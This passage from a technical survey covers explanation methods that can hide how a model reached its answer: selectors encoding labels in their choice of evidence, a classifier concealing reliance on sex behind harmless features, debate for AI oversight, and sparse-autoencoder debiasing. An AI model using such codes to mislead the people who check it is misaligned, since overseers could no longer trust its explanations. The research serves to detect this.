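The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the selected values alone. The left-hand side also takes into account that the selector chose them. For the 1,000 beer reviews, the two probabilities of a positive rating are 0.9 and 0.5. If the two sides are always equal, the selected values contain everything the explanation reveals about the label.

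The definition also covers codes that look like good evidence. Consider the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector could infer from "not great" that the review is negative, then select "terrible" because it is generally a stronger sign of a negative review. The selection seems convincing, even though "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

### Which scores penalise encoding?

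When a model encodes its answer in which features it selects, a test can give a high score to that code if the test's own model learns to read it. ROAR, a method from Hooker and colleagues that removes the evidence and retrains the model, has this weakness. Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs with a random half of the features hidden and then gives it the selected evidence. Hiding features at random, as Hase and colleagues also did, keeps the evaluator from learning the code. When given the single pixels selected by L2X, the evaluator was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing.

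They also built this idea into a select-then-predict model called REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random selections instead of the selector's choices. EVAL-X identified digits from REAL-X's rationales with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 11.4% to 56.9% for rationales from three models whose selector and predictor had trained together. On three artificial datasets, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which other features mattered, while the other models selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

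Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation. A strong detector gives every encoding explanation a lower score than every explanation that does not encode. They prove that ROAR is neither, and that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. Their own score, STRIPE-X, is a strong detector if its penalty is large enough:

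STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label carried by the choice of evidence)

The second term is the mutual information between E_v and y, given the selected values. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode.

One of their examples has the same structure as the troponin case. Suppose that the troponin result, the heart scan and the chest X-ray are each normal or abnormal with equal probability, independently of one another. The relevant image predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, and the other image is irrelevant. If EVAL-X is the average log probability that the evaluator gives to the true outcome, and α is 20, the scores are as follows (higher is better):

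| Explanation | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The relevant image only | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Troponin only | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR gives the second explanation its best score because removing the relevant image leaves nothing useful. EVAL-X correctly ranks the first explanation highest. But if explanations can contain only one item, the first is ruled out, and EVAL-X ranks the explanation that encodes highest.

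REAL-X has the same problem under such a limit. Puli and colleagues applied it to images divided into four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures, the upper or the lower, set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the relevant animal and left out the colour.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how to get a good EVAL-X score without investigating the model. The method looks up the model's prediction and selects the words in the text that are most typical of that class. With ten words from each film review, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough to escape detection. The evaluator does well because words such as "terrible" do predict a negative review, but the score doesn't measure whether the model used them.

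STRIPE-X avoids these failures in theory, but it ranks the troponin result alone above the relevant image, even though troponin alone gives no information about the outcome. A developer looking for a shortcut might well learn more from the image. Both parts of the score also depend on trained models, whose errors can make an explanation appear to encode the label when it does not. When the question is about a particular model, the labels should be that model's predictions, because the true labels would show only what predicts the disease.

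Puli and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3's explanations for short film reviews. Each review contained one adjective about the person's day and one about the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. The researchers asked the model to select every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective did so. The reviews came from a fixed template, so the figure may not apply to ordinary text.

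### Green and violet nodes

Evaluators trained with features hidden at random do not suit every task. If the correct answer depends on a count, hiding some items can change the answer. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in graph neural networks. These networks classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining version, a selector picks some nodes and a predictor classifies the graph from them.

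In their main example, each graph contains a random network of red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that are not connected to anything. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so they carry no information about the label. But a model can classify every graph correctly as follows:

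| Graph | Selector picks | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | Green node | Negative |
| More blue nodes than red | Violet node | Positive |

For a graph with 15 blue nodes and 12 red ones, the explanation is the violet node. The predictor uses only that node, so the explanation is faithful to the predictor in the usual sense. But the selector counts the nodes, and the explanation does not show this step. Another model could swap the meanings of green and violet and be just as accurate.

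Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a model can be an optimal result of training. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the graph determines its label, that the selector's scores fully include or fully exclude each node, and that every graph contains a particular node for each class. The expected loss is then as low as possible if the selector picks the node for the correct class and the predictor translates that node back into the class. The theorem covers the GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN designs.

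The reason is easiest to see for SMGNN. Its loss is the sum of the prediction error, a penalty of λ times the share of nodes selected, and a penalty for scores between 0 and 1. Consider a graph with 60 blue nodes, 38 red ones, the green node and the violet node. The code makes no errors, selects one node out of 100 and gives no node a score between 0 and 1, so its loss is 0.01λ. The selector has to pick at least one node, so no solution can do better. Selecting all the blue nodes would be a more informative explanation, but it would incur a penalty of 0.60λ.

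GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin also penalize each selected node, so the same argument applies. CAL has no such penalty, but the code reduces every term of CAL's loss to zero, so no other solution has a lower loss.

The theorem shows that a code can be optimal, but it does not guarantee that training will find one, and other solutions may have the same loss. Its setting is also artificial, because few real datasets have a suitable node in every graph. A second theorem relaxes this condition by allowing groups of nodes that differ from graph to graph. Selecting uninformative groups then gives a loss at least as low as selecting the real evidence, provided the groups are no larger.

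### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Common tests can miss these codes. Take a graph with 12 blue nodes and 15 red ones, for which the model selects the green node and answers "negative". Three tests would approve of this explanation:

- **Keep only the green node.** There are now no red or blue nodes, so the counts are equal and the answer is still "negative".
- **Remove edges at random.** The counts do not change, so neither does the answer.
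- **Remove the green node.** The predictor no longer receives its signal and becomes uncertain, which makes the node look important.

The first and last of these correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation and tries many combinations of the remaining nodes and edges. For a graph G with explanation R, selector e and predictor g,

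EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

where d measures the difference between two predictions. The whole model runs again on each smaller graph, including the selector. If the smaller graph happens to contain seven blue nodes and six red ones, the selector switches to the violet node and the answer becomes "positive". Something outside the explanation must therefore have affected the answer. An explanation that passes for every possible G′ resembles Darwiche and Hirth's sufficient reasons, except that the test only removes features and never replaces them.

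There are usually far too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers tested 50 random ones for each graph. They kept each unselected node with a probability of one half, then did the same for the edges. They rejected an explanation if any combination changed the answer or made the model very uncertain.

Developers can also deliberately make a model give misleading explanations, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers used such models to compare tests. The table shows the percentage of explanations known to be misleading that each test rejected for SMGNN. The sentences are short film reviews turned into graphs, with an unconnected comma and full stop added to each.

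| Data | Keep only the explanation | Remove edges | Swap in the rest of another graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Handwritten digits | 88 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 59 | 72 | 99 | 96 |
| Sentences | 8 | 4 | 14 | 54 |

EST was the most consistent test, but it still missed about half of the misleading explanations for coloured nodes and sentences. Random sampling is a likely cause of the misses on coloured nodes. If a graph has 60 blue nodes and 20 red ones, a random half will almost never contain as many red nodes as blue. In a similar test with GSAT, increasing the number of combinations from 50 to 1,000 raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

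A test could also score well here by rejecting every explanation. To check for this, the researchers trained models to select all the evidence needed for the answer. EST rejected at most 7% of these explanations on average, while the swapping test rejected between 35% and 93%, which makes its good results for digits and molecules less impressive.

### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues then trained models normally, without steering them towards particular explanations. The table shows the average accuracy and the percentage of explanations that EST rejected. The descriptions come from individual training runs that the researchers inspected.

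| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | One red node or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
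| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Single atoms, such as carbon |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Single atoms, such as carbon |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation, or words such as "and" |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

On handwritten digits, SMGNN classified most images correctly while selecting the background as its evidence, whereas GSAT usually selected the digit. On sentences, SMGNN selected words that could plausibly decide the rating, so the same design can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. Theorem 1 does not cover DIR, but DIR often selected the comma and the full stop for negative sentences, much like the beer-review model.

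For the coloured nodes, GSAT selected a red node as its explanation for negative graphs and a blue node for positive ones. A single node cannot show which colour is more common, because a graph can contain both. These explanations are the easiest to mistake for good ones because the selected nodes look relevant to the task.

These failures partly reflect the researchers' settings. They tuned the models to give short explanations and limited DIR to between 1% and 10% of the nodes, when it usually selected at least half. Codes may be rarer when explanations can be longer, though they used GSAT's standard settings throughout.

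The rejection rates also include false alarms, because half a molecule may be unlike anything in the training data. It is hard to say how many, since nobody knows the correct explanations for the molecules. Azzolin and colleagues accept the risk of false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

EST also cannot detect unnecessary evidence. On sentences, it rejected none of GSAT's explanations because GSAT selected every word, which left nothing outside the explanation to change. An explanation that highlighted the engineer's entire X-ray would pass for the same reason. It would include the hospital tag but would not show her that the network relied on it.

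## Evidence chosen by opposing players

Liu and colleagues' opposing selector made it less rewarding for a model to pass the answer through its choice of words, but did not rule it out. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, use a similar opponent to prove how informative the selected evidence must be. The names come from interactive proofs, in which a checker has to decide whether to accept evidence from a source it can't trust. The classifier has three parts:

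- **Merlin** selects features of the input that should lead Arthur to the right class.
- **Morgana** selects features of the same input that should lead Arthur to a wrong class.
- **Arthur** classifies the input from the selected features alone, without knowing who selected them, and may answer "Don't know".

The option to abstain helps Arthur resist codes. Suppose photographs of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky, and Merlin sends sea to mean "boat" and sky to mean "island". Morgana can send the sky from a photograph of a boat, so Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send something found in only one class, such as the boat.

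Two error rates measure how well this works, each taken from the class where it is highest. The completeness error, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the right class when Merlin selects the features. The soundness error, ε_s, is how often Arthur gives the wrong class when Morgana selects them. An answer of "don't know" counts as a completeness error but not as a soundness error.

### How informative the evidence must be

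Wäldchen and colleagues measure the quality of Merlin's features by their precision. For each input, they calculate what share of all inputs containing the features Merlin selected belong to the same class as the original input. Precision is the average of these shares. A precision of 1 means that the features determine the class. If the two classes are equally common, uninformative features have a precision of 0.5.

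Low error rates do not guarantee high precision. Consider 14 pictures in two classes:

| Class | Six of the pictures | The seventh picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever the picture contains one. Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly, and Morgana can succeed only on the other two, so both error rates are 1/7. But each particular fish appears in one picture of each class, so it is no evidence of the class, and the precision is 0.5.

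The code works because the fish are spread over six pictures in class A but are all in one picture in class B. Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures this imbalance. Among the pictures that contain fish, each fish appears in one sixth of those in class A and all of those in class B, a ratio of 6. For a whole dataset, κ is the largest average ratio that any set of features can produce.

The guarantee also depends on how good Morgana is at finding misleading features. The relative success rate, α, compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully. If α is low, a low soundness error may only mean that Morgana searched badly. If the larger class is B times the size of the smaller one, then

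precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

A minimum precision p above 0.5 also gives a minimum amount of information about the class. For equally common classes, this is 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Here are some values for equally common classes:

| ε_c | ε_s | κ/α | Minimum precision | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
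| 0.05 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.50 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.44 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | None |

The last row describes a pure code. For example, Merlin might select a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, when every review contains both. Arthur is always right with Merlin's help, but Morgana can always fool him by selecting the other mark, so the code shows up as a high soundness error.

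However, κ is unknown for most real datasets. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the largest number of features in any one input. For patches of a fixed shape in a 784-pixel image, that limit is roughly 784, and at that limit the guaranteed precision would be below zero even if both error rates were 5%. They conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a set of features with a high κ, particularly one that still worked on new data. This is plausible, but the guarantee for a real classifier then depends on that assumption as well as on the two measured error rates.

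### Hiding a person's sex

Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to test whether a model could conceal its reasons. They trained the classifier to identify a person's sex, which was one of the features in the record, so that it could stand in for an employer that hires only men. Merlin could send only one feature and was penalized for sending the person's sex.

When Arthur's training ignored Morgana, Merlin sent education for men and weekly working hours for women. The classifier kept discriminating by sex while its explanations looked harmless. When Arthur had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin sent the sex feature despite the same penalty for doing so. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination largely stopped.

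Post hoc explanations gave no such protection. The researchers trained an ordinary network for each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and penalized any attribution to sex. These networks were about 98% accurate, compared with 75% for a network that had no information about sex, yet none of the methods highlighted sex strongly.

They checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where the same few pixels recur often enough to measure precision directly. One set of pixels that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. Over ten training runs, the measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could send many pixels, but far too low when Merlin could send only a few. This supports the assumption that κ and α are moderate, though only for very simple images.

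In these experiments, Merlin receives the correct label along with the input, so the completeness score doesn't measure how accurate the system would be for an undiagnosed patient.

### A shortcut can pass

The bound is on information about the label in the data, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts. Like Liu and colleagues' opponent, Morgana can't stop a model from using a hospital tag that appears only on diseased patients' X-rays. The tag has a precision of 1, and both error rates can be zero.

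The census experiment shows the same thing. The researchers had removed two features, marital status and relationship, because they correlate strongly with sex. When the researchers put these features back, Merlin could avoid sending the sex feature and still achieve a completeness of 71%, mostly by sending relationship. Relationship is informative about sex, so Merlin is not using it as a code. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature is discrimination.

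A version of the bound also holds for biased datasets. A feature can predict the class less well in the world than in the data, but the difference is at most the amount by which the data misrepresent that feature. Suppose 98% of tagged X-rays in a dataset show disease, but only 50% of tagged X-rays elsewhere do. The data then misrepresent the tag by 0.48. So when Merlin selects a strange feature with high precision in the data, either the feature is informative or the dataset is biased, and deciding which requires knowledge from outside the dataset.

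This makes the method better at showing shortcuts than at judging them. It can still miss some, because Merlin may send the lesion rather than the tag when a patient has both.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use their own Morgana to check a company's hiring classifier, then inspect the selected features for race, sex or close substitutes. The auditor's Morgana would have to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin, or the audit could miss a code.

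### Debating over pixels

In the Merlin-Arthur design, Arthur judges each player's evidence separately. In a debate, the judge considers both players' evidence together. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge unaided. Their hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They tested a simple version with handwritten digits and a neural network as the judge:

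1. Train the judge to recognise digits from four or six random non-black pixels, then fix its weights.
2. Show the whole image to two players. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.
3. Let the players take turns revealing one non-black pixel each.
4. Compare the judge's scores for the two digits, given the revealed pixels. The player whose digit scores higher wins.

The players chose their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, using the judge to evaluate them. For each image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits, and the honest player had to beat every one. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge preferred any wrong one. The table shows the percentage of images for which the correct digit won, averaged over which player went first:

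| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 85.2 | 59.7 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 88.9 | 74.4 |

The last column is the closest comparison with random pixels, because in both the judge chooses among all ten digits. Debate still helps there, but by 11.5 and 15 percentage points instead of 37 and 29.5. Commitment makes lying harder because the honest player can choose pixels that count against one particular digit.

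Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the players could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player could otherwise have disproved an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. The best evidence was the absence of something, as with the missing watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs.

The judge learned from random pixels before the game began, so it could not learn a code from the players. Jethani and colleagues' evaluator has the same protection. But the experiment tests whether debate leads the judge to the right digit, not whether the judge has good reasons for choosing it. If the judge had learned to recognise a digit by a watermark, the honest player could win by revealing the watermark.

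### A debate that succeeds with uninformative evidence

Wäldchen and colleagues show with a counterexample that their bound does not carry over to debate without further assumptions. Each input is a pair of numbers. One class contains pairs such as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the other contains pairs such as (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6). Except at the ends of the list, each number appears once in each class, so a single number gives no information about the class.

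Merlin always sends the smaller number. Arthur chooses the pair with the largest total among those that fit the numbers both players send. For the pair (3, 4), Merlin sends the 3, which fits both (3, 4) and (3, 2), and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4). Morgana can't prevent this, because sending the 3 again changes nothing and sending the 4 leaves (3, 4) as the only pair that fits.

Arthur is always right, although Merlin's evidence has a precision of only 0.5. If Arthur had to judge each number separately, as in the Merlin-Arthur design, both error rates would be at least one third. The code depends on Arthur knowing that Merlin sends the smaller number. A judge like the one in the digit experiment would not know this, but a judge trained with the players could learn it.

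In a design by Yu and colleagues, one classifier receives the selected evidence and an opposing classifier receives the rest. This design has a similar weakness. For the fish and fruit pictures, the opposing classifier again succeeds only on the two crowded ones, so a high score would not show that the selected fish are informative.

### Debates about a classifier's own features

Other researchers use debate to explain a classifier that already exists. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) introduces a method in which two players argue over features from inside the classifier. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, develop it further. Both methods involve three steps:

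1. Replace the classifier's internal features with the nearest entries in a learned list, called a codebook.
2. Train a surrogate, a second classifier that tries to reproduce the first one's predictions from the codebook entries.
3. Train two players to take turns selecting entries, one for the predicted class and the other against it.

For a picture of a cat, one player might select the ears and eyes as evidence for "cat", while the other might select the fur and forehead as evidence for "dog". In the later version, the second player argues for the classifier's second choice, and each player may interpret the other's evidence differently. A feature that the second player offers against the prediction can strengthen the first player's support for it.

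Both papers measure faithfulness by how often the result based on the debated features matches the original classifier's prediction. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* reports that this agreement rises with the length of the debate, and that the players choose different features about 40% to 60% of the time. For a DenseNet-121 network, Kori and colleagues report agreement of 99% on animal faces and 96% on human faces. The corresponding scores were 70% and 74% for Grad-CAM, and 54% and 59% for LIME.

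If a surrogate gives the same answers as a classifier, that is weak evidence that it does so for the same reasons. For example, a surrogate that recognises lesions would match a classifier that reads hospital tags on every patient who has both a lesion and a tag, or neither.

The surrogate also appears to be an imperfect copy, based on Kori and colleagues' figures. Given all the codebook entries for an image, it identified 78% of the animal faces correctly, while the original classifier identified 96%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 18% of the images, even though agreement was 99% on the debated features. Label encoding might explain the 99% agreement, because the original prediction determines which class's codebook supplies the image's features and which players take part.

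Neither paper deliberately adds a shortcut for a classifier to learn. In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, Kori and colleagues suggest that the players' arguments help reveal shortcuts, but they leave the question to future work. They test "biased" classifiers, but they created the bias by switching 10% of the labels at random, which gives a classifier no spurious cue to learn.

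### Scenes with a misleading colour

Two later methods were tested on CLEVR-Hans, a deliberately confounded dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A rule about the objects determines the class of each scene, but in the training images an irrelevant property also predicts it. For example, the large cubes in one class may all be grey. This link does not hold in the test images, so a model that relies on colour does worse on them. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes and CLEVR-Hans7 has seven.

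Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, argue that reliance on a surrogate limits the faithfulness of the two debate methods. In their own model, the players do the classifying. One network divides the image into objects, and two players take turns selecting objects until they agree on the class with enough confidence. The players share a reward for confidence in the correct class, so neither opposes the other. The table shows accuracy, as a percentage, on images with and without the misleading link:

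| Model | CLEVR-Hans3: with link | CLEVR-Hans3: without | CLEVR-Hans7: with link | CLEVR-Hans7: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 93.1 | 60.9 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Classifier that receives every object | 86.6 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Two cooperating players | 78.5 | 52.6 | 77.6 | 70.2 |

The cooperating players lost about 26 percentage points on CLEVR-Hans3. Teoh and colleagues partly blame the object representations, which mix up size, colour and shape. But the classifier that received every object used the same kind of representation and lost only one point, which suggests that the game also contributed. The part of each player that selects objects sees the whole scene, while the part that classifies sees only the selection. Without an opponent, nothing in this design discourages label encoding.

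Survey participants still rated the explanations highly, giving them an average of 4.3 out of 5 on whether they would help identify errors or biases, higher than for LIME or Grad-CAM. The survey measured participants' impressions and did not test whether they could find the misleading colour.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) restores the opponent. Its method gives Merlin and Morgana a list of concepts, such as the properties of each object, instead of pixels, which makes the design practical for larger images. On ImageNet, Arthur was right 67.0% of the time with concepts from Merlin and 35.1% of the time with pixels. The researchers treat the bound as motivation and do not calculate it, because κ and α can't generally be estimated from data.

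They also varied the share of clean images, which lack the misleading link, in the training data. The table compares test accuracy with that of a similar classifier that receives all the concepts and has no opposing players:

| Clean images in training | CLEVR-Hans3: no players | CLEVR-Hans3: opposing players | CLEVR-Hans7: no players | CLEVR-Hans7: opposing players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
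| 1% | 94.8 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 96.1 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| 20% | 98.1 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

Without clean images, the opposing players did not remove the shortcut. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images than on images with the misleading link, and 6.2 points lower on CLEVR-Hans7. The paper's text says the method had the highest test accuracy in every setting, but on CLEVR-Hans3 the classifier without players scored higher, by less than the variation between training runs.

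Including 105 clean images, or 1% of the training data, reduced those gaps to 2.3 and 3.5 points. This fits the theory, because Morgana can exploit a misleading cue only if it also appears in images of another class, and the clean images may include such cases. An opponent therefore seems most useful when the data already contain a few exceptions to the shortcut. To find the shortcut, a developer would need to see the misleading colour in Merlin's selection, but these accuracy figures don't show how often it appeared there.

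## A gender cue among the internal features of a biography classifier

Explanations that select words, pixels or objects suit cues that are in a particular place, but a biography can reveal a person's gender in many places, through pronouns, first names and words such as "husband". Another approach is to find the features inside the network that respond to gender and switch them off.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. They trained it on biographies from a public dataset called Bias in Bios, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted profession perfectly, and the classifier could fit the labels equally well by using either one. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

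The classifier mostly learned gender. It named the right profession for 61.9% of the test biographies, but its answer matched the person's gender for 87.4% of them, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Since the four groups are the same size, these figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

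### Sparse decision layers

An earlier method examines only the network's last step. The last layer of many networks multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, every class draws on 2,048 features, far too many for a person to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features but fitted new weights β with a penalty:

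penalty = λ × ((1 − α)/2 × Σ β² + α × Σ |β|)

The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, and about 20 features per class can be enough for good accuracy. The sparse layer chosen for ImageNet classified 72.2% of images correctly, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary layer. With only the ten highest-weighted features for each class, the sparse layer scored 69.8%, but the ordinary one fell to 58.5%. A short list of features therefore describes the sparse layer much better than the ordinary one.

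Wong and colleagues then showed online workers images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. The workers described any pattern the images shared and said whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Patterns in the surroundings counted as spurious, such as a chain-link fence for the class "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited fences and water into other photographs, the network with the sparse layer switched its predictions to those classes.

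The method also exposed a fault in a toxicity classifier. Other researchers had retrained the classifier to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as toxic, but it now treated them as evidence against toxicity. When the word "christianity" was added to toxic comments, the version with a sparse layer classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The figure was 62.2% for the classifier without that layer, so the explanation had found a real fault in the classifier even though it described a modified version.

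However, a sparse layer only shortens the list of features. A single unit in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes even a short list hard to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem. A language model represents each piece of text internally as lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as the sum of a few features from a very large set:

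1. Calculate a strength f_i for every feature from x, replacing negative values with zero.
2. Multiply each strength by that feature's direction v_i, which is a fixed list of numbers.
3. Add up the results and a constant b to get a reconstruction, x̂.

In symbols,

x = b + Σ f_i v_i + ε

where ε is whatever the reconstruction misses. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ f_i

The first term favours accurate reconstructions. The second makes active features costly, so training favours a reconstruction that uses few of them.

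Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on many parts of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using about two billion tokens of general text. Each autoencoder had 64 features for every number in the activation, but on average only 3 to 215 features were active at once, depending on the part of the model. The term ε accounted for up to about a sixth of the variation in the activations.

Nobody tells an autoencoder which concepts to find. A person has to work out what each feature means from the text that activates it.

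### Estimating each feature's effect

The next step is to find the features that matter to the classifier. Marks and colleagues measured its error on a biography as m = −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct profession. The effect of a feature is the change in m when its strength is set to zero:

effect = m(f_i = 0) − m

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is

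effect ≈ (∂m/∂f_i) × (0 − f_i)

Suppose the classifier gives a 0.90 probability that a female nurse is a nurse. A feature that responds to "she" has a strength of 2, and the gradient is −0.3. The estimated effect is −0.3 × −2 = 0.6, which would lower the probability from 0.90 to about 0.49.

This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to zero. When checked against exact effects on a grammar task, the estimate was usually accurate but too low for some early parts of the model. The researchers therefore used a version of integrated gradients with ten steps.

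Sixty-seven features had an effect above the threshold. Because the method estimates each feature's effect separately, it could miss features that duplicate each other, just as removing only "superb" or only "moving" made each word look unimportant in the film review.

### Switching off 55 features

The researchers then examined the 67 features by hand, in a procedure they call SHIFT. To decide whether each feature was relevant to a person's profession, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off.

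One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they switched it off. They kept another because it responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and set them to zero. Afterwards, they also tried retraining the final linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

The table shows the results on the balanced test set, as percentages. The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

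| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons neutralised, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features switched off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

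SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, though it did slightly worse on its worst-performing group. Most of the improvement came before retraining. Features chosen by human judgment worked as well as those chosen by an automatic method with access to the balanced data.

SHIFT does not need balanced data because a person who knows the classifier's purpose judges which features are relevant to it. This judgment cannot come from the data when all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, because "she" and "hospital" both predict nursing. The person can immediately tell that "hospital" is the proper evidence, provided that separate features respond to the two words.

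The researchers also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, the network's original units, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, the classifier still relied heavily on gender. Raters gave the autoencoder features that mattered most for this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers, so other people might have found the features harder to understand.

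The experiment is weaker evidence that SHIFT can find a cue nobody expects. The method does not require the user to name the cue in advance, which is an advantage over testing a concept such as "hospital tag". But the people who judged the features had chosen the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. Someone unfamiliar with the project might well have noticed the pattern too, since many of the features detected pronouns or names, but nobody tested this.

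### Deleting the words instead

A simpler method can do about as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too easy to show the value of sparse autoencoders, because a classifier can recognise these professions from individual words. The post's main example is a classifier that used only a language model's initial representation of each word. Trained on the biased biographies with gender-related words deleted, it was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on the original unbiased data. This result comes from a single run with a different language model, and the same approach worked less well with Pythia.

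The keyword classifier in the table supports the same criticism. Its only input is the similarity between a biography and 20 words such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". It used no balanced data and no autoencoder, yet it was 83.3% accurate.

Both alternatives require the developer to know in advance either the cue to delete or the evidence to keep. SHIFT would be more useful for a cue that nobody had thought of, or one that no list of words could capture, such as writing style. The biography task does not test either case.

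### Missing and mislabelled features

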